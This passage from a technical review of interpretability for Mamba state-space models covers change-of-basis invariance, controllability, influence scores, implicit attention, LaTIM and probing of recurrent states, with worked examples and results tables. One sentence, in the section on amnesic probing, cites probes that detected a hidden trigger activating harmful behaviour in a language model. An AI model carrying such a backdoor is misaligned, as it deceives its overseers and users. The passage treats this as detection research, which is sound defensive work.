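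The rest of the Mamba-2 block leaves less freedom to change the state's coordinates. By default, Dao and Gu apply the SiLU function separately to each entry of the write and readout vectors. Their equations for splitting a block across processors convolve only the main input, but Mamba-2 code commonly runs the write and readout vectors through the short convolution too, with a separate filter for each entry.

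The convolution and SiLU both tie the vectors to the given axes. Because the filters differ, the convolution rules out most mixtures of entries but still allows rescaling. SiLU also rules out rescaling, because doubling its input does not double its output. In addition, SiLU never returns a value below about −0.28. The example's T would turn a write vector with entries 0 and 5 into one with entries 5 and −5, and SiLU cannot produce −5. For typical weights, reordering a layer's dimensions is the only change that keeps the layer in the same form.

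The axes of a trained Mamba-2 head are not arbitrary, because operations such as SiLU act separately on each entry of the B and C vectors. They don't separate rates of forgetting, as they do in Mamba-1. Acting on each entry separately may encourage training to put distinct pieces of information on separate axes, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. SiLU also matters little to performance. In Dao and Gu's comparison, perplexity was 11.66 with SiLU and 11.58 without any such function, and they suggest that leaving it out may be simpler. A Mamba-2 variant with neither SiLU nor convolution on these vectors would have no preferred axes.

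### What survives a change of basis

A token's contribution to the output does not depend on T. The contribution of token s at token t is C_t Ā_t ⋯ Ā_(s+1) B̄_s u_s, and every T that enters this product cancels with a T⁻¹. In the three-token example, the tokens contribute 0.504, 0.52 and 4 in both systems. The first token writes (8, 0) to the state, the two mixed decay steps turn this into (0.504, 0.496), and the readout takes the first number.

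Replacing the state h with Th also doesn't change what a linear probe can decode, provided the probe's training doesn't penalize large weights. A probe computes a weighted sum w h, and the weights wT⁻¹ give the same sum when applied to Th. In the example, a probe with weights (1, 0) decodes the value 3 from the original state. A probe with weights (1/2, 1/2) decodes the same value from the new state, as half of 5.024 plus half of 0.976. Judging by the weights, however, the information seems to sit in one dimension of the original state but to be spread over two dimensions of the new one.

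This equality no longer holds if the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights. The sum of the squared weights is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the same property would be easier for a penalised probe to learn from the new state. Differences in probe accuracy between two layers can partly reflect the scale and orientation of their states.

| Quantity | Any invertible T | Reordering and rescaling only |
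|---|---|---|
| Share of the output per token | unchanged | unchanged |
| What an unpenalised linear probe can decode | unchanged | unchanged |
| Share of the output per state dimension | changes | unchanged, apart from the order |
| Value held in a state dimension | changes | changes |
| Probe weight on a state dimension | changes | changes |

Integrated gradients computed on the state's coordinates have the same problem as per-dimension shares, because a change of basis can preserve their total but divide it differently among the dimensions.

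### Stored information and used information

A state can also hold information that never affects an output. In control theory, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring its state to any chosen value. It is observable if its outputs and the known inputs are enough to work out its initial state.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, give the standard tests for systems with constant parameters. The system is controllable if the vectors B, AB, A²B, up to A^(N−1)B, span all N dimensions. It is observable if C, CA, CA² and so on do the same. With unit steps, the three-token example passes both tests. A write of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.1) one step later, which points in a different direction.

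Suppose the example also has a third state dimension that never decays, with write weight 1 and readout weight 0. After the three tokens it holds 8, the sum of everything written to it. A probe could read this number perfectly, but the dimension does not affect any current or later output, so the system is no longer observable.

A state dimension with a readout weight of zero can still affect the output when the decay mixes dimensions. After the change of basis, the second dimension has readout weight 0, but part of its content moves into the first dimension at the next step and reaches the output from there. The system remains observable because observability doesn't depend on the choice of basis.

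If a system with constant parameters is controllable and observable, any system of the same size with the same input-output behavior differs from it only by a change of basis. Without observability, such systems can differ in other ways. For example, changing the decay rate of the unread third dimension would not affect the output.

In a selective layer, C_t varies from token to token, so content that the layer does not read at one token may matter at the next. Showing that a layer never uses a piece of stored information therefore requires checking more than one readout. Selectivity also makes Mamba-2's large states useful. If a head's write and readout vectors were constant, its single decay number could shrink the write vector but not change its direction. The state would stay on one line, and the other 63 of its 64 dimensions would add nothing.

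The tests give only a yes or a no. To measure degree, control theorists use the controllability Gramian, which for constant parameters is

W = BBᵀ + ĀBBᵀĀᵀ + Ā²BBᵀ(Ā²)ᵀ + …

The larger an eigenvalue of W, the less input it takes to move the state a given distance along the corresponding eigenvector.

### Influence scores for image models

In *X-VMamba*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) used these ideas to build a method for explaining image classifiers. They studied VMamba models, which cut an image into patches and run a selective recurrence over them in four scanning orders. The method gives each patch an influence score in each layer, averaged over the four scans.

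Mabrok and Zafari first measured how strongly each patch affects the final state. The resulting maps highlighted almost only the corners of the image, where the scans begin and end. They call this an artefact of the analysis. The score described the final state correctly, since early writes to the state do fade, but the classifier doesn't use the final state. It averages the outputs at all the patches.

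They therefore replaced it with a score that adds up a patch's effect on every output from its own position onward:

score(k) = |C_k B̄_k| + Σ_(j>k) |C_j Ā_j ⋯ Ā_(k+1) B̄_k|

They call this the Jacobian method, after the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. A single backward sweep over the sequence computes the scores for all patches. Mabrok and Zafari's printed formula omits the factor Ā_j from each of the later terms, so it does not match Mamba's update rule. In the three-token example, the correct scores are 2.726, 2.26 and 4, but the printed formula gives 4.6, 4 and 4, which moves the first token from second place to first.

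Their other score uses the Gramian and needs no sweep. For each state dimension, it multiplies the squared readout weight by B̄²/(1 − ā²), where ā is the decay factor at that patch, and adds the products across dimensions. This assumes that the decay factor at one patch applies forever, but in a selective layer each later patch has its own decay factor. The first two tokens of the example both get a score of 2.34, although the tokens that follow them differ.

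The Gramian score also keeps only the diagonal of W. W has off-diagonal entries even when A is diagonal, because one input writes to several dimensions at once, and dropping these entries makes the score depend on the basis. Take a Mamba-2 head with two state dimensions, a constant decay ā, and B = C = (1, 1). Its score is 2/(1 − ā²). After the change of basis from the example, B is (2, 0), C is (1, 0), and the score doubles to 4/(1 − ā²), although the recurrence still computes the same function. The Jacobian score doesn't have this fault because it sums over the dimensions before taking the absolute value.

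Mabrok and Zafari tested only the Jacobian score. They trained MedMamba, a medical image classifier, on mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells, and compared maps from its first three layers. In the first layer, the scores were spread fairly evenly over the image. In the deeper layers, fewer patches had high scores, and the highest scores grew. On sample images, the deeper maps concentrated on the borders of skin lesions, on the tissue around breast masses and on individual cells. The distribution of scores also varied considerably with the scanning order.

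Mabrok and Zafari conclude that the model learned clinically meaningful patterns, and they describe the method as faithful by construction. The evidence for the first claim is visual. They did not measure how much the high-scoring patches overlapped with regions that doctors had marked, or remove those patches to see whether the diagnosis changed.

The second claim holds at most within one layer and with the selective parameters held fixed. A patch also sets its own step size, write vector and readout vector, and the formula omits the patch's influence through them. Mabrok and Zafari acknowledge that the analysis treats each layer separately and doesn't capture the gates, normalisation and residual connections in between. They leave a single map from input to final output for future work. In *MambaLIFT*, a preprint on the same type of model, Kakati and Puhan (2026) distinguish controllability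 analysis, which describes influence on the internal state, from their own method, which divides up a change in the class score.

The score contains no term for the class that the model predicted. It would produce the same map for an image whether one asked why the model said "melanoma" or why it did not say "mole". Nor does it tell apart patches that raise an output and patches that lower it. The size of the input is missing as well, and in the three-token example this reverses the order:

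| Token | Jacobian score | Input | Contribution to the sum of all outputs | Contribution to the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.726 | 4 | 10.904 | 0.504 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2 | 4.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The third token has the highest score but contributes least to the sum, which a classifier with averaged outputs would use. If the first input were 0 and the step sizes stayed the same, its score would still be 2.726, but it would contribute nothing to the sum.

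In their paper on language models, Mabrok and Zafari applied a version of the score to three Mamba models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. This version takes absolute values within each state dimension, so effects that cancel in the readout still count. It also omits the step size from the write, so a large step does not raise a token's score even though it makes the layer write that token more strongly.

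On reasoning prompts, the mean score was 127 for the small model and 214 and 292 for the two larger ones. The last third of the layers scored between 6 and 11 times as high as the first third. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the score as a measure of model capacity and of how work is distributed over the layers. But doubling a Mamba-1 layer's readout and skip weights and halving its output projection doubles every score in the block without changing the function it computes. Differences in raw scores between models or layers may therefore reflect only how the weights are scaled.

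The results on position are also hard to interpret. Generated tokens scored lower than prompt tokens, with ratios from 0.75 to 0.97, and Mabrok and Zafari infer that the prompt is the main influence on the output. But the score adds up a token's effects on all later outputs, and tokens near the end have fewer outputs after them. Prompt tokens would therefore score higher even if every token affected each later output equally.

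## Token-to-token weights recovered by unrolling the recurrence

Mabrok and Zafari's Jacobian score adds up the sizes of one patch's effects on all later outputs. Keeping those effects separate, with their signs, gives a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, like the weights in an attention layer. Ali and colleagues derived this table for Mamba in 2024 and call its entries implicit attention because the layer never computes them.

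### The implicit attention formula

Write Ā_t for the decay exp(Δ_t A) and B̄_t for the write factor Δ_t B_t. The state starts at zero, so substituting each update into the next gives

h_1 = B̄_1 u_1

h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 u_1 + B̄_2 u_2

h_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 u_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 u_2 + B̄_3 u_3

and so on. Each token's write stays in the sum as a separate term and picks up one decay factor for every later token. Multiplying the state by the readout vector C_i gives the output y_i = α_(i,1) u_1 + … + α_(i,i) u_i, in which token j has the weight

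α_(i,j) = C_i Ā_i Ā_(i−1) ⋯ Ā_(j+1) B̄_j

The decays are exponentials, so their product depends only on the sum of the step sizes after token j:

Ā_i ⋯ Ā_(j+1) = exp((Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_i) A)

In the three-token example, tokens 2 and 3 have step sizes of 1 and 2. By the last token, the first state dimension therefore retains (1/2)³, or an eighth, of what token 1 wrote, and the second retains a thousandth. The full table is:

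| Output | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 2 | – | – |
| y_2 | 0.6 | 2 | – |
| y_3 | 0.126 | 0.26 | 4 |

Multiplying each weight in the last row by its input (4, 2 and 1) gives the contributions already found, 0.504, 0.52 and 4. The weights alone would be misleading here, because token 2 has about twice the weight of token 1 but half the input, so the two contribute almost equally.

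Ali and colleagues compare C_i to the query of an attention layer and Δ_j B_j to the key. The decay between them has no counterpart in attention, and it makes the weight of token j depend on every token from j+1 to i. The weights also don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative and a row need not sum to one; the last row of the example sums to 4.386.

With a diagonal A, each token-to-token weight is a sum over the state dimensions. For the last output, the first dimension contributes 0.125, 0.25 and 2 to the three weights, and the second contributes 0.001, 0.01 and 2. Because the sum removes the state dimensions, the table of weights is the same in every basis and doesn't show what a given state dimension holds. Skipping the sum would leave a separate table for each dimension, but those tables depend on the choice of coordinates as much as the per-dimension shares do.

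The number of tables is a practical obstacle. Ali and colleagues compare a small Vision Mamba, an image classifier with 384 channels per layer, with a transformer of similar size that has 3 attention heads per layer. Each channel has one table for each of its N state dimensions, so a Mamba layer has roughly 100N times as many tables as an attention layer. Summing over the state dimensions leaves one table per channel, but a Mamba-1 language model with 48 layers of 2,048 channels still has 98,304 tables for each text. For a text of 2,000 tokens, they would contain nearly 200 billion weights. Ali and colleagues say a main limitation of their method is that the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the text's length.

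### Combining the tables into one map

Within a layer, the channels' tables differ only because A and the step sizes differ. Ali and colleagues average the tables over the channels, then combine the layers in one of three ways, each adapted from work on transformers.

The simplest method, raw attention, averages over the layers as well. Attention rollout adds 1 to each token's weight on itself to account for the residual stream, then multiplies the tables of successive layers together to trace paths between tokens through the network. Mamba-Attribution does the same, but first multiplies each layer's table by the gradient of a class score with respect to the block's output and drops the negative values. Only Mamba-Attribution can give different maps for different classes.

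Averaging the weights over channels loses information. If token 5 has a weight of 1 in one channel and −1 in another, its average weight is zero, even though later operations may use both channels.

Ali and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet photographs by blacking out between 10 and 90 percent of each image's pixels in order of relevance and recording the classifier's accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. With the most relevant removed first, where lower is better, Mamba-Attribution had an area under the accuracy curve of 16.6 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for the equivalent method on a transformer. With the least relevant removed first, where higher is better, the areas were 39.6 and 48.1 percent. Ali and colleagues warn against concluding from these results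 that one model is more explainable than another, since the models themselves may react differently to black patches.

They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects in the images. Mamba-Attribution classified 74.7 percent of pixels correctly as object or background, and the transformer method 79.3 percent. With attention rollout, Mamba scored higher, at 71.0 percent compared with 66.8 percent for the transformer.

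Vision Mamba collects its answer in an extra classification token. The maps also showed that patches near this token influenced it markedly more than distant ones did, whether the token was in the middle of the sequence or at one end. Exponential decay would produce this pattern.

### Adding the convolution and the gate

The implicit attention formula covers only the recurrence. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended it to most of the Mamba block. For one channel and one given text, they write the token-mixing part of the block as a product of four matrices:

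H = G α S K

K applies the short convolution, so its rows contain the same few filter weights, shifted by one position from row to row. S applies the SiLU function and has on its diagonal the values that SiLU's sigmoid factor takes at each token of a given text. α contains the implicit attention weights, and G has the gate values on its diagonal. Mamba-2 adds one more diagonal matrix for its normalisation. The formulation leaves out bias terms and the projections that mix channels.

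The same approach works for other recurrent networks whose gates depend on the input. Zimerman and colleagues derive matrices for Griffin, RWKV, RetNet and HGRN, which all combine a linear recurrence with some kind of gate. The derivation for RWKV is slightly simplified because it ignores how the network mixes neighbouring tokens in the values it stores.

They repeated the ImageNet tests on the same Vision Mamba with both versions of the weights:

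| Method | Recurrence only, most relevant first | Extended, most relevant first | Recurrence only, least relevant first | Extended, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

Lower is better in the two columns where the most relevant pixels are removed first, and higher is better in the other two. The extended weights improve every result. Ali and colleagues had suspected that Mamba lost accuracy in both tests because it is unusually sensitive to black patches. But the classifier here is the same, and it loses much less accuracy when the least relevant pixels are removed first, so the earlier maps must account for a good part of the original loss.

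Zimerman and colleagues also removed one component at a time and measured how well the map overlapped with the object's outline:

| Components in the formula | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5% |
| Without SiLU | 62.4% |
| Without the gate | 55.8% |
| Recurrence only | 53.2% |
| Without the convolution | 50.6% |

The convolution matters most, although it reaches back only a few positions. Adding the gate without the convolution gives worse results than using the recurrence alone, so the components' benefits don't add up independently. Overlap with the object is an indirect test, since a classifier may rely on the background, but the experiment with blacked-out pixels also favours the full formula.

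The language experiments used AMPLIFY, a method that adds explanations of example answers to a model's prompt. On Snarks, one of three test datasets, a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 44.5 percent with an ordinary prompt. Adding explanations based on the original weights raised this to 53.1 percent, and using the extended weights instead raised it to 56.2 percent, so most of the gain came from having explanations. Averaged over the three datasets and two model sizes, scores were 1.2 percentage points higher with the extended weights than with the original ones.

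### How LaTIM follows a token through the block

These maps still average over channels, whereas the block's output projection combines the channels with learned weights. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) follows each token's contribution through that projection as well, splitting a Mamba-1 block's output at token i into one vector for each earlier token j.

1. The convolution places token j in the channel values of its own position and the next few. LaTIM splits each of those values into the parts that came from different tokens.
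2. SiLU acts on the sum of the parts. LaTIM applies it to each part separately, which is an approximation.
3. The recurrence carries the parts to token i. LaTIM multiplies each part by the implicit attention weight for the position where the convolution placed it and adds up all the parts that came from token j. The skip term enters here too.
4. The gate multiplies the result, channel by channel, by the values it has at token i.
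5. The output projection mixes the channels and returns a vector as wide as the residual stream.

In Mamba-2, the normalisation before the projection divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. LaTIM holds that number fixed at its value for the given text.

The second step, SiLU, is the obstacle because applying it to each token's contribution and adding the results doesn't give the same value as applying it to the total. Suppose a channel's value after the convolution is 1, made up of 2 from the current token and −1 from the previous one. SiLU turns 1 into 0.73. Applying it to each part separately gives 1.76 and −0.27, which add up to 1.49, about twice the true value. Pitorro and Treviso also tried replacing SiLU with polynomial approximations around zero, but these had larger errors in every layer.

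Zimerman and colleagues' treatment of SiLU avoids this error. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, and multiplying both parts by it gives 1.46 and −0.73, which add up to SiLU's output of 0.73. A drawback of this method is that it treats the sigmoid as a fixed number, although both tokens helped determine it. Pitorro and Treviso did not include this version in their comparison.

To display contributions on a map, LaTIM reduces the vector for each pair of tokens to a single number in one of three ways. The first is the vector's length. The second, ALTI, measures how much closer the contribution brings the output to its final value. It sums the absolute values of the output's entries, subtracts the same sum for what remains after removing the contribution, sets negative results to zero, and scales the scores to sum to one. The third, ALTI-Logit, takes the dot product of the contribution with the output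 vector of the predicted word, and uses the weights of earlier layers to trace the result back to the input tokens.

The choice can reverse the ranking. Take two tokens whose contributions add up to the output (3, 1), and a predicted word with the output vector (0, 1):

| Token | Contribution | Length | ALTI score | Direct effect on the word's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
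| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

Token 1 dominates the output, but only token 2 raises the score of the predicted word. Length and ALTI describe only what a block does at a token, while ALTI-Logit measures an effect on the prediction.

### Copying, translation and retrieval

Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM on a task where the right answer is known, training small models (13 million parameters) to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A model that copies token 20 must get it from token 20 of the original, so the important pairs lie along a diagonal of the table. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct pair higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision penalizes incorrect pairs among the highest scores more heavily.

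Pitorro and Treviso use the name Mamba-Attention for the implicit attention weights of Ali and colleagues. MambaLRP, which exists only for Mamba-1, passes the output score backwards through the network using a fixed rule for each operation.

| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 average precision | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
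| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LaTIM, length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

LaTIM with vector lengths finds nearly all the right pairs on Mamba-2, but on Mamba-1 it only slightly outperforms the plain implicit weights. The standard of comparison also depends partly on the methods under test. Pitorro and Treviso counted three neighbouring diagonals as correct because heatmaps from those methods showed activity around the exact diagonal. MambaLRP does worse than guessing, but it distributes the whole network's score, while the implicit weights came from the one layer where the model had learned to copy.

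Translation gives MambaLRP a better showing. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models to translate German into English and checked whether each English word drew on the matching German word. The alignment error rate is 0 if a method's word pairs agree with the reference and 1 if none do. On a set of sentences with reference alignments, the error rates were:

| Method | Layers | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-1, 370M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 370M |
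|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Attention | best one | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mamba-Attribution | best one | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| LaTIM, length | best one | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | best one | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | all | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MambaLRP | all | 0.50 | 0.47 | – | – |

Among the methods that cover the whole network, MambaLRP beats ALTI-Logit in both Mamba-1 columns of the table above, and it also beats ALTI's best layer there. On two further datasets, German to English and French to English, where a program supplied the reference alignments, it beats ALTI-Logit in all four Mamba-1 comparisons. LaTIM with vector lengths has the lowest error for Mamba-1. It leads MambaLRP by only 0.03 to 0.04 in the table, but by 0.18 to 0.19 on the two further datasets. However, LaTIM's results come from the best of up to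 48 layers, and someone without reference alignments wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Pitorro and Treviso used the German–English task to measure the effect of the SiLU approximation too. They took a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, replaced SiLU with another function or with nothing, and continued training on about a billion tokens of web text before fine-tuning it to translate. The decomposition error is the average difference between a layer's real output and the sum of LaTIM's contributions:

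| Measure | SiLU, no further training | SiLU, further training | ReLU | No function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, layers 0–16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Error, layers 16–32 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Error, layers 32–48 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Alignment error rate | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Translation quality (COMET) | 83.4 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 83.3 |

The decomposition error grows with depth and disappears only in the model retrained without SiLU. That model translates about as well as the others, so retraining can make the decomposition exact without hurting translation much, but the original model's decomposition remains approximate. The alignment error rate hardly changes when the decomposition error disappears, so the approximation had little effect on the ranking of words in this task.

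They also used LaTIM to examine how pretrained Mamba-2 models fail. A 1,024-token text contained two or four named keys, each with a number, and the model had to give the number for one of them. With two keys, the 370-million-parameter model was right 65.4 percent of the time when asked about the first key and 47.3 percent when asked about the second. With four keys, it was right 53.6 percent of the time for the first and 26.7 percent for the later ones. In one error, the model gave the first key's number instead of the second's, and LaTIM's map showed correspondingly strong weights on the first key.

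This preference for the beginning is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found when they hid a single statement in a document, and decay alone can't explain the preference. A similar preference appeared when the model had to name the most frequent made-up words in a text. The first few of one word's 68 occurrences had much higher scores than the rest. Within a single layer, later occurrences go through fewer decay steps, so their lower scores probably reflect weaker writes or a poorer match with the readout vector.

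### What fixed selection leaves out

All these weights use the step sizes, write vectors and readout vectors that the layer computed for the given text. They measure what each token wrote to the state, but they don't measure how that token changed the way the layer handled the other tokens.

In the three-token example, token 3 erases most of what tokens 1 and 2 left in the state. The implicit weights reflect this loss in the small contributions of tokens 1 and 2, but they don't attribute it to token 3. Skipping a token by setting its step size to 0 reveals this missing effect.

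| Skipped token | Final state | Output without the token | Effect of the token | Contribution from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.5, 2.02) | 4.52 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| 2 | (3, 2.04) | 5.04 | −0.016 | 0.520 |
| 3 | (4, 2.4) | 6.4 | −1.376 | 4.000 |

A token's effect is the original output, 5.024, minus the output without that token. For token 1 the two methods agree, because there was nothing before it to erase. Token 2 adds 0.52 to the output but reduces token 1's contribution from 1.04 to 0.504, so its net effect is almost zero. Token 3 adds 4 but reduces the combined contribution of the earlier tokens from 6.4 to 1.024. By the weights, token 3 contributes by far the most to the output, but removing it would raise the output from 5.024 to 6.4.

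The weights are correct for a narrower change. If token 3's input were 0 but its step size were still 2, the output would fall by exactly 4. In a real Mamba layer, no edit to the text can make this change on its own, because Δ_t, B_t and C_t depend on the same input. The full derivative of an output with respect to an input has a second part for this dependence:

∂y_i/∂u_j = α_(i,j) + Σ_k (∂α_(i,k)/∂u_j) u_k

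For simplicity, the formula covers a single channel. Implicit attention is only the first term. The sum contains token j's influence through selection, including its effect on how much of each earlier token is retained.

Token 3 could erase without writing anything. If its input were 0 and its step size 2, its contribution would be 0, but skipping it would raise the output from 1.024 to 6.4. A token that marks the start of a new document might work like this, and a map of implicit attention would leave it blank. The map also doesn't show that the last token's readout vector determines which parts of the state reach the output.

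Attention maps for transformers have a milder form of the same problem. Softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a token with a high weight lowers the weights of the others, and the map doesn't attribute this reduction to that token either. But in a transformer the reduction depends on the token's own weight, so a token with zero weight doesn't lower the others at all.

Skipping tokens isn't a ready replacement for the weights. The three effects in the example sum to −0.888, not 5.024, because tokens 2 and 3 both erase part of what token 1 wrote and the losses overlap. Each effect therefore shows what would happen without a particular token, but together they don't divide the output among the tokens.

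The extensions of implicit attention have the same problem. Zimerman and colleagues' matrices and LaTIM's vectors include the convolution and the gate, but both keep the selective parameters at their recorded values and treat the gate as a fixed multiplier. A decomposition error of zero does not rule out the problem, since the contributions in the three-token example also add up exactly to the output but give token 3 the wrong sign for the effect of skipping it. Mamba-Attribution solves part of the problem. Its gradient includes the effect of a block's output on selection in later layers, but the method multiplies that gradient by weights that hold selection fixed within the block.

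## What probing classifiers can read from the state

Implicit attention divides a layer's output among the tokens that wrote to its state. Researchers also want to know what a state contains at a given moment, such as the sentiment of a sentence or a phone number from earlier in the text. Their usual tool is a probe that they train to predict one such property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, write a linear probe as

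ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the vector of internal values, W and b are the probe's weights, and g turns its scores into a prediction. Training changes W and b but not the model. If the predictions are accurate on new texts, the property is decodable from h. A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers between h and the prediction.

### Which array to probe

In a state-space model, a probing classifier's input h can be the recurrent state, the token output or the residual stream. Mamba-130M, the smallest released Mamba model, has 24 layers. In each layer, the recurrent state has 1,536 channels with 16 dimensions per channel, or 24,576 numbers. The token output has 1,536 numbers, and the residual stream has 768.

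A probe on the token output or the residual stream may succeed without using any information from the layer's hidden state, because both also carry information that bypasses the recurrence.

The recurrent state is so large that a probe can fit its training labels even when the state doesn't encode them. A linear probe with 24,576 weights and a constant term can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 24,577 examples, as long as their states have no special alignment. CoLA, a common test of grammatical judgement, has about 8,600 training sentences, so a probe on the full state could label all of them correctly even if the labels were random. Researchers therefore have to test probes on new examples and compare the results with controls.

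### Controls

Barez and colleagues recommend the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. It replaces the real labels with random ones, for example by giving each word a random part of speech that it keeps wherever it occurs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe identifies 95 percent of the real parts of speech but also learns 90 percent of the random ones, its selectivity is 5 points, and most of its success may come from memorising words.

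Two simpler baselines are always choosing the most common class and training the same probe on a model with random weights. For a recurrent state, it also helps to train a probe on the layer's current input u_t. If that probe is as accurate as the one trained on the state, the state probe's accuracy is not evidence of memory.

Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works, since a complex one may itself compute the property. They also mention a score based on description length, in which a property counts as more strongly encoded when a simpler probe can extract it.

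### Decodable, usable and used

A probe that beats its controls shows that a property can be decoded from the state. It takes further evidence to show that the state holds the property in a form the layer can read, or that the model uses it.

A property that a probe can decode may not be in a form the layer's readout can use. Suppose one state dimension never decays and counts the ones in a string of zeros and ones. A nonlinear probe can learn whether each count in its training data is odd or even. A linear probe on this dimension has a single threshold, so it can't separate a count of 1 from counts of both 0 and 2. The layer's readout C_t · h_t is also a weighted sum, so it can't extract the answer either, although a later layer might compute it.

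Telling whether a count is odd or even is the simplest case of state tracking, which *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) defines as working out the state of the world after a sequence of updates. A harder case is finding the final order of several objects after a series of swaps. A state that only shrinks, like Mamba's, can't track whether a count is odd or even over arbitrary lengths. According to *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026), a one-layer variant that allows negative decay factors should manage that case and no other. If a probe finds the answer in ordinary Mamba on short strings, the probe may have learned to convert a count into odd or even. Testing the probe on strings longer than any in its training data would help to reveal this.

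Other recurrences can represent such a property explicitly. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes a state of six numbers, one for each possible order of three objects. When the order is certain, one number is 1 and the rest are 0, so a linear probe could read it directly. If it's equally likely that someone swapped objects 1 and 2 or objects 1 and 3, two numbers are 0.5. The update has to move values between state dimensions, which Mamba's diagonal decay can't do.

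To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's internal values. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of h that lies along the probe's weight vector w:

h̃ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

In the three-token example, a probe with weights (1, −1) computes the difference between the two state dimensions. After the third token, the state is (3, 2.024), so the difference is 0.976. Removing the probe's direction changes the state to (2.512, 2.512), but the output is still 5.024, so the layer doesn't use the difference at this token. Suppose a fourth token follows, with a step size of 1 and an input of 0. The output is then 1.702 from the original state and 1.507 from the altered one, because the two dimensions decay at different rates, so the difference does affect the output at the fourth token.

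Barez and colleagues warn that a model may still use a property even if removing information about it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, since a second copy may survive elsewhere. Removal can also damage other information along the same direction. Neither problem matters when a probe is used only as a detector. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that detected when a hidden trigger had activated harmful behaviour in a language model, scoring above 99 percent where guessing would score 50.

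### A reported collapse of the final state

The most striking negative result on a recurrent state comes from Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*. They suspected that Mamba's recurrence might produce sentence summaries as a by-product, and compared four ways of getting one vector per text from a frozen Mamba-130M:

1. The patch method divides the text into patches of 32 tokens and takes the output at the last token of each patch. These outputs have already passed through the gate and the output projection. Most single sentences fit into one patch, so for them this is simply the output at the last token.
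2. Mean pooling averages the same kind of output over all tokens.
3. The final-state method takes the recurrent state after the whole text and averages it over the 16 state dimensions, which leaves one number per channel.
4. Orthogonal injection changes the recurrence so that each new write loses half of its component along the existing state. Wagh and Singh applied it without retraining the model.

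The five benchmarks were SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), STS-B (how similar two sentences are in meaning) and IMDb (the sentiment of long reviews). For all but STS-B, the probe was a small network with one hidden layer. For STS-B, Wagh and Singh compared the vectors directly by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The table also includes RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size that reads text in both directions. The last column gives the average similarity between the vectors of paired sentences.

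| Method | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA correlation | MRPC accuracy | STS-B rank correlation | Average cosine similarity on STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch method | 80.5% | 0.246 | 73.0% | 0.316 | 0.9999 |
| Mean pooling | 84.4% | 0.253 | 71.4% | 0.236 | 0.9966 |
| Final state | 79.0% | 0.000 | 69.9% | 0.281 | 0.9992 |
| Orthogonal injection | – | – | – | 0.259 | 0.9999 |
| RoBERTa, mean pooling | 87.7% | 0.475 | 76.6% | 0.650 | 0.9839 |

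The patch method had no consistent advantage. On IMDb, mean pooling reached 87.2 percent, while a linear model on the patch vectors reached 73.7 percent.

The CoLA column gives the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer. With the final state, the probe labeled all 1,043 validation sentences grammatical, including the 322 ungrammatical ones, and the correlation was zero in all three training runs. Wagh and Singh measured an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the states of unrelated sentences. They conclude that the probe's input was effectively constant, so it could only learn to choose the majority class.

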